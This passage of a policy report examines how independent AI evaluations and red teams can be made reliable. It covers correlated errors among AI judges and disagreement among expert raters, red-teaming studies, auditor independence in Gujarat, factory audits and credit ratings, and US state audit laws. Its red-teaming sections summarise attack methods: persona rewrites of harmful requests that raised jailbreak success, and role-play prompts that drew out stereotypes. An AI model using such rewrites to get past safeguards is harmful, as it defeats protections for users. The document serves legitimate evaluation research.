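Some of the disagreement came from differing definitions rather than mistakes. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence and two treated it as parody. Cut-offs also changed the results. When a GPT-4o judge scored answers from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6 per cent if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3 per cent if only 5s did. Adding judges can't settle differences over definitions or cut-offs. It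 can correct mistakes, but only if the judges don't all make the same ones, and checking that requires answers with known correct labels. The labels here came from one person, so even they are only a point of reference.

Agreement among judges can also mislead. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a test of ten AI judges on 1,133 pairs of answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the actual number of judges. It gives about 3.5 for the ten judges, and would give fewer than five for even an unlimited number of such judges. Using different model families or styles of prompt did not remove the shared errors.

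*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent ones. The panel's majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if the judges' errors had been independent, and adding judges beyond the fifth barely helped. If several evaluators score their results with AI judges like these, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the number of evaluators suggests.

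### Three psychiatrists

Human experts don't necessarily provide a more reliable standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. After practising with a shared scoring guide for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm.

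Their reliability, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. This measure also falls when the answers are all of similar quality, so the low figures may exaggerate the disagreement a little. Scores differed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where they were on average 0.60 points from the mean, and least on answers about attention deficit disorder, where the average was 0.46 points.

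Reliability was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer set out the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 2 out of 5 to 92 per cent of answers because so few reminded users that they were talking to an AI. Another thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not to pose as therapy. Their average scores were 1.7 points apart.

A more precise guide could have made both psychiatrists apply the same rule, but it wouldn't have settled which rule was right. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a compromise that no expert holds. Here, a second expert mainly shows that the verdict depends on a choice of values, rather than correcting the first expert's error. A developer could pick the expert whose values suited it. Three people are too few to show how often experts differ this much.

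### Varying the tester and the judge together

In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) varied both the tester and the judge in one experiment at Microsoft. Seven AI models served in both roles, in all 49 combinations, with the Chinese model Kimi as the only target. The tester used the judge's verdicts on earlier answers to decide what to try next.

The choice of tester accounted for 73.9 per cent of the variation in failure rates, the choice of judge for 5.6 per cent, and the particular pairing for 20.5 per cent. But GPT found failures in 58 per cent of its tests on average, compared with 26 per cent for the next best tester. Recalculating from the published table without GPT's seven runs gives 40 per cent for the tester, 22 per cent for the judge and 38 per cent for the pairing. Each pairing had only one run, so the figures for pairing include chance variation.

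With GPT as tester, the failure rate was 28 per cent when Claude judged and 77 per cent when Gemini did. When the two judges scored the same stored conversations, each counted 4.1 per cent of answers as failures, so Gemini wasn't obviously readier to count an answer as a failure. Its feedback may have led GPT to real weaknesses that Claude's didn't, or it may have accepted poorer evidence from GPT's more elaborate tests. Independent labels for those runs would have shown which explanation was right.

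In STAR, by contrast, the attacker's race and gender made no detectable difference. This is compatible with Microsoft's experiment, in which the testers differed greatly in skill.

### Testing for stereotypes about oneself

Some stereotypes are hard for outsiders to recognise. In South Korea, people often assume that graduates of universities outside Seoul are less able. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of such universities to spend 45 minutes each red-teaming chatbots for this prejudice.

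The participants made 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful. They often drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in competitive neighbourhoods wanted only graduates of prestigious universities, and asked the chatbot to play such a parent gossiping about a tutor after an interview. An outsider might not have thought of this attack, but the study had no group of outsiders for comparison and the participants judged their own attacks, so the results can't show that the participants found more than others would have.

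The work raised participants' distress by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, but their individual self-esteem didn't change measurably. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a sense that their future might not turn out well. The researchers had already excluded seven applicants at greater risk of trauma, so a less careful project might do more harm. Many participants also valued protecting others like themselves, and 14 wanted more time.

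Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the distress came from seeing insults to one's own group rather than insults in general. If members of a targeted group contribute most as judges, as STAR's results suggest, outsiders could reduce the burden on them by doing more of the attacking, though judges would still have to read the insults.

### Simulated personas

A cheaper method is to have an AI model imitate different kinds of tester. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests in the voice of various characters, then tried the rewritten requests on six models. Without a character, the attack success rate was 15.3 per cent. A "historical revisionist", one of two invented experts, raised it to 25.7 per cent. A stay-at-home mother lowered it slightly to 14.3 per cent, and a yoga instructor to 13.3 per cent.

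Results were better when the software invented a suitable character for each request. Invented experts succeeded 22.3 per cent of the time and invented ordinary users 16.0 per cent. The ordinary users' requests had the most varied wording of any condition.

An earlier version of the study, *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), found that the mother and the yoga instructor both did slightly better than no character. It tested only GPT-4o, and the advantage disappeared when the later version tested six models. A benefit from varied testers on one system may not carry over to another.

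These experiments tested ways of prompting an AI model, not people. GPT-4o wrote every character's lines and judged the answers, so anything it tended to overlook could be missing throughout. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the characters can be stereotypical. They also had 11 professionals write their own characters. Some held back when the character was themselves and pushed harder when it was fictional. If that is common, asking testers to draw on their own identity may make their attacks milder.

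### Mixed teams and the public

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a mixed red team with a uniform one, or experts with members of the public, on the same system with the same amount of time. Large public exercises have not included such a comparison.

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three experiments, all in late 2024. The first was an American pilot open to any adult resident, and 457 people enrolled. Their tasks included getting a meal planner to give dangerous advice about food. The organisers chose the testers for the second experiment, on office software, from the 30 highest scorers in the pilot. The third, with the Singapore government, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

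Kennedy and colleagues argue that the public knows local norms that company teams do not. This is plausible, particularly for the exercise in nine languages, but no expert team attempted the same tasks. A public exercise can also easily end up with a narrow group of testers. The organisers chose the 30 people on the second team because they had excelled at one contest, so they may have shared certain skills even though, according to the organisers, their backgrounds varied widely.

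### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied evaluators' funders, contracts or managers. Ren and colleagues learned from interviews that managers can hold a red team back, but interviews can't measure how many flaws go unreported as a result. To measure that, researchers need a system whose flaws they already know.

A small study in medicine shows the value of planting flaws for an auditor to find. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes eight models, some predicting whether patients would die and others whether they would die or become dependent on care. The researchers set their judging rules before training any of the models, and reversed the effect of one factor, such as age, in each. An AI auditor then searched each model for its flaw three times by sending queries. It found seven of the flaws every time but never the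 eighth, while an audit script found all eight.

The auditor missed one flaw in eight. If its misses had been independent, it would have missed a given flaw three times in a row only about once in 500. A different method found the flaw, whereas running the auditor again would probably have wasted money, though one flaw is very little evidence. Without a list of the right answers, nobody would have known that a flaw remained.

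An experiment on organisations could work the same way on a larger scale. Researchers would make two copies of an open-weight model and plant 40 flaws in each, ranging from rude answers in one language to dangerous behaviour with tools. Several groups should choose the flaws, because a single group's choices would favour evaluators who think like that group. The researchers would record the flaws, their severity and the scoring rules before the evaluation began. If an evaluator reported a flaw that hadn't been planted, the researchers would try to reproduce it and count it against the evaluator only if they couldn't.

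Suppose twelve evaluators took part, including non-profits, security firms, consultancies and university groups. The researchers would randomly choose six to receive the full budget for the first copy and half the budget for the second, and the other six would receive the reverse. All would have the same access and work separately. For each copy, the researchers could compare the six evaluators on the full budget with the fifteen possible pairs of evaluators on half the budget each. This would show whether two organisations together find more than a single organisation with the same total budget.

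To test whether differences between paired evaluators help, the researchers would record each evaluator's funding, methods and expertise before the tests began, then check whether less similar pairs missed fewer of the same flaws. Larger evaluators could also enter two separate teams. If two teams from one organisation did as well together as teams from two organisations, the benefit would come from having a second team rather than a second organisation. The researchers could also randomly assign half of the evaluators to use a common brief and let the others write their own.

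The experiment would need to be large. If a pair of evaluators finds 80 per cent of 40 flaws, the standard error is about six percentage points, so one pair could easily look better than another by chance. The thirty pairs would also share members, so they would provide less information than thirty unrelated pairs. Few specialities have twelve evaluators to recruit.

The same set-up could test independence separately from diversity. Researchers could randomly tell some evaluators that a client would read their report before deciding whether to rehire them, and promise the others a fixed fee and the freedom to publish. Comparing each evaluator's test records with its report would show whether it had left out flaws it found. If evaluators hoping for more work found as many flaws as the others but reported fewer, hiring more varied testers would not fix the underreporting.

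## Evidence from other auditing industries

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat studied the independence of auditors who measured factory pollution. Studies of credit ratings and of factory working conditions cover many more cases, but the auditors in those studies were not assigned to clients at random.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and report to the plant and the state regulator. On paper the system had strict safeguards. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

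Plants, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that disclosed a price had paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement for two years. The trial included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

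- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, so the plant could neither choose a lenient auditor nor dismiss a strict one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. This covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
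- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges re-checked some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

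Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant had met the limit. The new rules reduced this figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

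The new rules didn't end false reporting. Under them, 39 per cent of auditors' particulate readings were still in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 14 per cent of re-checks.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the scheme. The comparison also separates the effect of independence from that of diversity. The firms kept the same staff and expertise, and their reports differed under the new rules because they no longer needed to please the plant and knew that somebody might check their work.

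### Did the plants become cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where readings were less than one and a half times the limit. A slightly dirty plant therefore had little reason to cut its pollution, even when its audit was truthful.

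The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues thought the high readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

By the researchers' tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 more per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial.

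### Why the trial can't separate the four rules

The trial was too small to test each rule on a separate group of plants, so every plant in the treatment group came under all the rules. Some of the rules would probably have achieved little alone. If a central pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in work. If auditors had received higher fees without re-checks, they could have kept the extra money or shared it with the plant.

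Two weaker pieces of evidence suggest that re-checks and paying auditors for accuracy both mattered. Auditors' pollution readings rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. The researchers introduced this rule for every plant in the treatment group at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if their work there had recently been re-checked.

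The trial gives little support to rotating auditors, a popular remedy. Gujarat already made audit firms leave a plant after three years, and false reports were still common. A firm that has to leave one plant still wants other plants to hire it. Rotation may work better if someone other than the client picks the replacement.

In the United States, three former chairmen of the securities regulator supported requiring public companies to rotate their auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not include this requirement. A drawback of rotation is that each new auditor has to learn the client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments may need to last longer than a year in industries where auditors have to learn about each client. The same is probably true of audits of AI developers, because an outsider can take weeks to understand their internal systems.

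### Factory audits: payment, familiarity and the team

Companies that buy goods from factories abroad often require audits against a code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what affects the number of violations that auditors record. In a later summary of the work, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) put the sample at nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors recorded fewer violations in each of these circumstances:

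- The supplier paid for the audit, rather than the buyer.
- The team had visited that supplier before.
- The team had less experience or training.
- All the members of the team were men.

The result for payment is consistent with that of the Gujarat trial, and it comes from a different industry and many countries. It is weaker evidence of causation than the trial, because suppliers that arrange their own audits may differ from those whose customers arrange them, for example by having better working conditions.

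Repeat visits are harder to interpret. A returning team may find fewer violations because it has become friendly with the managers, or because it looks in the same places as before and misses the same things. But it may also find fewer because the factory fixed the ones found last time, which would be a success.

METR faces the same question when it goes back to Anthropic. Sending one returning reviewer and one new reviewer would keep some of the knowledge and add a fresh view.

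The finding on all-male teams comes closest of any in these studies to showing that a varied team finds more problems. Women may notice different problems, or workers may tell them different things. Firms that send mixed teams could also be better at auditing for other reasons. The result is about the people in a team, so it can't show whether hiring a second audit firm would help.

The factory study also lacks independent re-checks like those in Gujarat, so a higher count of violations could mean more false accusations. This is less likely because well-trained teams, which should make fewer mistakes, recorded more violations.

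### How Fitch's growth affected credit ratings

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the rating of American corporate bonds until the 1990s. They then faced growing competition from Fitch, which, like them, charged the companies that issued the bonds. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to test whether competition improved the older agencies' ratings between 1995 and 2006. They calculated Fitch's share from about 1.1 million bond ratings, and their main test of company ratings had 19,630 observations.

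The older agencies gave better ratings where Fitch's share was higher. An increase of one standard deviation (14 percentage points) in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step rise, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. After Becker and Milbourn controlled for fixed differences between companies and for changes in their finances, the estimate fell to one company in nine and was marginally statistically significant.

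The ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting default. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, compared with only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. These figures come from one version of the analysis, and only about 1 per cent of the observations ended in default.

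Becker and Milbourn suggest that the change occurred because competition reduced the future profits that had made a reputation for accuracy worth protecting. Ratings shopping probably doesn't explain it, because S&P and Moody's rated almost every public corporate bond whether or not the company paid.

The main weakness of Becker and Milbourn's study is that Fitch did not expand at random. They found no link between Fitch's growth in an industry and that industry's profits or demand for debt, and they got similar results when they predicted Fitch's later growth from its share in 1995. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

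The dispute leaves it uncertain whether Fitch made ratings worse. Neither study suggests that Fitch improved them, although politicians and regulators had often recommended more competition as a way to improve ratings.

### A competitor paid by investors

Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, charged the investors who used its ratings. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. The sample had 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011.

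After Egan-Jones arrived, S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in credit risk, according to a summary by CFA Institute (2014), a professional body for investment analysts. Share prices also fell more when S&P downgraded a company, which suggests that the downgrades contained more new information. S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones rated a company lower than S&P did. This suggests that S&P wasn't just copying Egan-Jones, since it would then have followed the higher ratings too.

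An agency that depends on the same customers as its rivals can win business by being lenient. Egan-Jones had nothing to gain from leniency towards companies that didn't pay it, and its low ratings could embarrass S&P when a company got into trouble. This plausibly explains why Xia's result differs from Becker and Milbourn's. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when. It may have started covering a company when investors were already worried about it, and S&P may have been responding to the same worries. The fact that S&P responded only to lower ratings doesn't fully rule this out.

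Egan-Jones may also have changed companies' behaviour. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company. The effect was stronger where agencies paid by the companies they rated tended to inflate ratings. An outside evaluator could similarly lead an AI developer to disclose problems that it expects to become public anyway.

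Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with the three large agencies and found no general advantage for either investor-paid or issuer-paid ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. S&P could be the better agency today and still have improved because of scrutiny from Egan-Jones. But the result counts against assuming that an evaluator will do better work just because it takes no money from developers.

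### Other new agencies

Three other studies look at different markets. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) examines ratings of government debt between 2000 and 2016. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* examines ratings of insurance companies, which A.M. Best provided without a major rival until S&P entered the market. *Asymmetric trading responses to credit rating announcements from issuer- versus investor-paid rating agencies* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes research by Hu and colleagues on China Bond Rating, an agency founded in 2010 that combines payment by investors with a public-utility model.

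| New or growing agency | What it rated | Change in established agencies' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fitch | American companies | Higher and less accurate, or no higher, depending on the study |
| Egan-Jones | American companies | More responsive to risk |
| China Bond Rating | Chinese bonds | Less inflated and more informative |
| S&P | Insurers | More informative |
| Fitch | Governments | Higher |
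| DBRS | Governments | Lower |

The two agencies paid at least partly by investors both seem to have improved their rivals' work. The other results are mixed. DBRS was relatively lenient, yet S&P and Moody's gave lower ratings after it gained business. Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, so the results for governments can't show whether quality rose or fell.

The insurance case suggests that the value of adding a rating agency depends on how many already exist. A lone agency tends to put quite different insurers into the same broad class and leaves some unrated, so a second agency can add useful distinctions. Becker and Milbourn concluded from their results that reputation works best when competition is modest. If only one organisation can evaluate an AI risk, a second evaluator could add a lot even if developers paid both. A third or fourth paid in the same way might add less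 and give developers more lenient evaluators to choose from.

A credit rating agency that charges investors has to keep its ratings from people who haven't paid, which is a large drawback. Agencies once sold their ratings to users, but most had begun charging the companies they rated by the early 1970s, around the time that cheap photocopying made it hard to stop customers from sharing ratings. An AI evaluator funded by subscribers would also have to keep its reports from non-subscribers, including most of the public.

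### Selling other services to the client

Money from a client can influence an auditor even if none of it pays for the audit. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Baghai and Becker (2018) found that rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies that also bought other services from them. Accenture's other business with Anthropic creates a similar conflict, though in that case each company pays the other.

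The best-known failure of this kind is Arthur Andersen's audit of the energy company Enron. The accounting firm earned millions of dollars from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts, and Koivula and Tlaie blame this income for the firm's failure to act on signs of fraud. The case also shows the limits of relying on a few large firms, even though such firms should have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without a regulator.

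Separating assessors from commercial work can also make their judgements more accurate. Griffin and Tang (2011), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two teams at one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. An AI evaluator that must take developers' money could similarly keep the people who write its findings away from those who negotiate its contracts, though both would still work for the same owners.

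### Would the same rules work for AI?

Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against legal limits, but AI evaluators mostly have no such limits. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that American governments have yet to fully establish or harmonise the criteria for independent verification organisations. An evaluator could therefore choose a lenient definition of failure, as METR could have done with its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a re-check would not prove the evaluator wrong.

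Random assignment would still stop a developer from choosing the evaluator with the most lenient definition. But until evaluators agree on definitions, some developers would get a strict evaluator and others a lenient one by chance, and readers would find it hard to compare the results.

AI test results are in one way easier to re-check than pollution readings. A plant's emissions change from day to day, and an operator who knows when the auditor is coming can run the cleaning equipment that morning. An AI developer can keep an exact copy of the model an evaluator tested, so that a second team can repeat the test months later. Repeating the test would expose invented results, but it would provide little evidence about the next version of the model. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined.

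The engineering colleges re-checked the auditors' work using the same methods, so they would have missed any pollutant that was not on the official list. Such re-checks were enough in Gujarat, where the main problem was dishonesty, but they would not reveal flaws that honest AI evaluators tend to miss together.

Paying evaluators for accuracy could make this problem worse. If they earned more when their results matched a re-check, they would have a reason to copy the re-checker's methods, and diversity would fall. Paying them to find planted flaws would be safer, provided the flaws were varied and the evaluators couldn't guess what they were.

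Reputation probably also influences AI evaluators less than it influences rating agencies. Defaults are rare, but agencies rate thousands of companies, so investors eventually learn which ratings were poor. But there may be no AI catastrophe for many years even if several evaluators are careless. Smaller incidents can provide some feedback, though an evaluator that predicts those well may not be good at judging the most serious risks.

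AI developers are few, so each client matters more to an evaluator. A team of pollution auditors could check up to 15 plants a year, so a full team that lost one plant lost about 7 per cent of its work. An AI evaluator with four equal clients would lose a quarter. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia (2011), which compared ratings from an agency paid by companies with those from one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. If AI evaluators respond in the same way, those that depend on developers' fees could face more pressure than the auditors in Gujarat did. METR takes no fees, so for METR the comparison applies only to the loss of access.

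Random assignment would be harder in AI evaluation because the field is so small. The trial had 42 active audit firms in its first year, while a given AI risk may have two or three competent evaluators. Each evaluator would expect to meet the same developer again soon. The developer couldn't dismiss an evaluator it disliked, but it could be less helpful the next time to one that had written a harsh report.

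In Gujarat, the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit and could strike off a dishonest auditor. These penalties did little to keep auditors honest until somebody regularly checked their readings, but they gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up once the readings became more truthful. Kalkar and colleagues point out that independent evaluation of AI still relies largely on the goodwill of a few companies. A developer that gets an unwelcome report may fix the problem, but it may also stop inviting evaluators. Similar reforms in AI therefore seem more likely to make evaluations more honest than to make developers fix the problems that evaluators find.

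Access may be the most important difference. Agencies can rate an ordinary company's bonds from its published accounts, so the company can't escape a bad rating by refusing to pay. But the issuer of a complex debt product can avoid a rating by withholding the details. An evaluator paid by insurers or business customers could likewise test publicly available AI models without the developer's help, and might put pressure on other evaluators, as Egan-Jones apparently did on S&P. But developers can withhold unreleased models and internal safety records, much as issuers can withhold the details of complex debt products.

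Under the new rules in Gujarat, auditors no longer depended on plants for work or money, and plants had to use the auditor they were given. A common fund for AI evaluation could copy the payment rule, but developers would still decide who could see their unreleased models. They could keep out strict evaluators unless they were also required to admit the evaluator the fund chose.

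## Laws, standards and funding schemes for independent evaluation

Four US states passed laws on independent AI evaluation in 2026, but none requires developers to accept an evaluator chosen by someone else. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, but will let them choose which one. California will approve evaluators but won't require anyone to use them. Connecticut has set up a small pilot, and Virginia is studying the idea. The main duties in Illinois and California start in 2028 or 2029, so for now the closest thing to common rules is a voluntary standard that evaluators wrote.

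### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum released AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation, in December 2025. The conditions cover access, time, freedom of analysis, payment, recusal and disclosure. Transluce's invitation to the public launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, advertised "a new standard for independent evaluations".

The access condition matters because an evaluator sometimes needs to see what a system was doing partway through a task, not only its final answer. Kalkar and colleagues cite the standard on this point and on the time allowed for evaluation, because some developers have wanted results so quickly that evaluators could not be confident in them. Freedom of analysis means the evaluator decides how to interpret its results, as METR did when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator's pay must not depend on what it finds. Anyone who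 directly owns shares in the company being evaluated, or has an immediate relative who does, should not take part in the evaluation. Disclosure lets readers check whether an evaluation met the other conditions.

There appears to be no public list of the evaluators and developers that follow AEF-1, and nobody seems to publish checks on whether they do. The forum's members presumably support it, but membership doesn't show that any particular evaluation met the conditions.

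Evaluators and developers disclose more about some conditions than others. Payment is the easiest to check. OpenAI and Apollo Research both rule out fees that depend on results, and METR takes no fees. Published agreements sometimes state how long an evaluator has, but not whether that is long enough. Recusal is the hardest to check because readers rarely learn who held shares or who stepped aside. Staufer and colleagues scored evaluation reports from before AEF-1 on how much they disclosed, and a researcher could score reports from 2026 in the same way to see whether the standard has made any difference.

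An evaluator can't meet the conditions on access and time unless the developer agrees to them. AEF-1 gives the evaluator grounds to refuse a bad offer, but the developer can then go to a rival evaluator that accepts less. Refusing would work better if most competent evaluators did it together, which is one advantage of having a forum.

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require independent audits of AI developers. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among these companies.

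Each company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. From 2028, it must hire a third party every year to audit whether it has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to test any model. A company whose framework promised one short outside test a year could pass the audit by having that test done.

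The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the law doesn't define "financial interest". Anthropic's $1 million investment in Goodfire would surely count, so Goodfire could not audit Anthropic. Accenture is a less clear case, because it sells and uses Claude but might not own any part of Anthropic.

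The auditor must receive everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to work on company premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on the terms for outsiders working inside developers, accepts that such controls can protect sensitive material, but warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. An auditor that has to leave its notes behind may struggle to defend its findings if the developer later disputes them.

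Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish the report and a summary. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material it removed and why. The state can also ask for the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. The law does not explicitly give the auditor the right to dispute a redaction in public, a right METR has at Anthropic.

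Compulsory publication makes ratings shopping harder, but the audit provisions don't cover an auditor that the developer dismisses before the report is finished. Suppose each auditor independently has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a particular breach. If the developer could twice replace an auditor that noticed it, the public would learn of the breach only if all three auditors noticed it, a 12.5 per cent chance. Requiring developers to report every auditor they hire and dismiss would largely close this gap.

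Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A damaging audit could cost the company more than that in lost customers. That risk is probably the stronger incentive, but it also gives the company a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

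### California

California's SB 813 creates an official category of evaluator, the independent verification organisation (IVO). By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide what applicants have to show to qualify. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider applicants' technical expertise, their methods and how they handle conflicts of interest. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO.

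The law explicitly does not require any developer to use an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. An IVO does not have to publish its findings, but it must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding. These reports could fill some of the gaps that researchers found when they tried to trace evaluators' funding, but only for evaluators that apply.

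An early version of the bill would have created much stronger demand. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a court would have presumed a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing it proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Both incentives are weaker under the final law, which treats an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive.

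Legislators also dropped a planned commission of specialists. In July 2026 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee still described the commission as writing two sets of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and a more demanding one for best practice. Instead, the agency will convene working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems, but they will advise on the rules for those who examine their own companies.

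A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors whether or not they are IVOs. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law without joining a public register. The ban doesn't appear to cover academic research or ordinary red-teaming. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor:

- must not have a financial, business or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable audit fee is acceptable;
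- must not audit a system or process that it helped to design or run;
- must not assign anyone who had a major role in the audited work as the client's employee during the previous 12 months;
- must not let its staff seek a job with the client during the audit.

An earlier draft of California's law also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them start negotiating one as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues wanted cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between client and auditor, but California kept only the one for moves from client to auditor.

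AB 1405 could make individual audits more honest. But the report goes to the company that commissioned it, and no one is required to publish it, so a company could still commission several audits and mention only the most favourable one.

### Other American schemes

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, lets the state approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check AI systems against standards that the state sets. Kalkar and colleagues report that using an IVO is voluntary, and that companies can cite the result of a check in their favour in some civil cases. With at most five IVOs and many uses of AI, there may be only one approved specialist for a given risk, or none.

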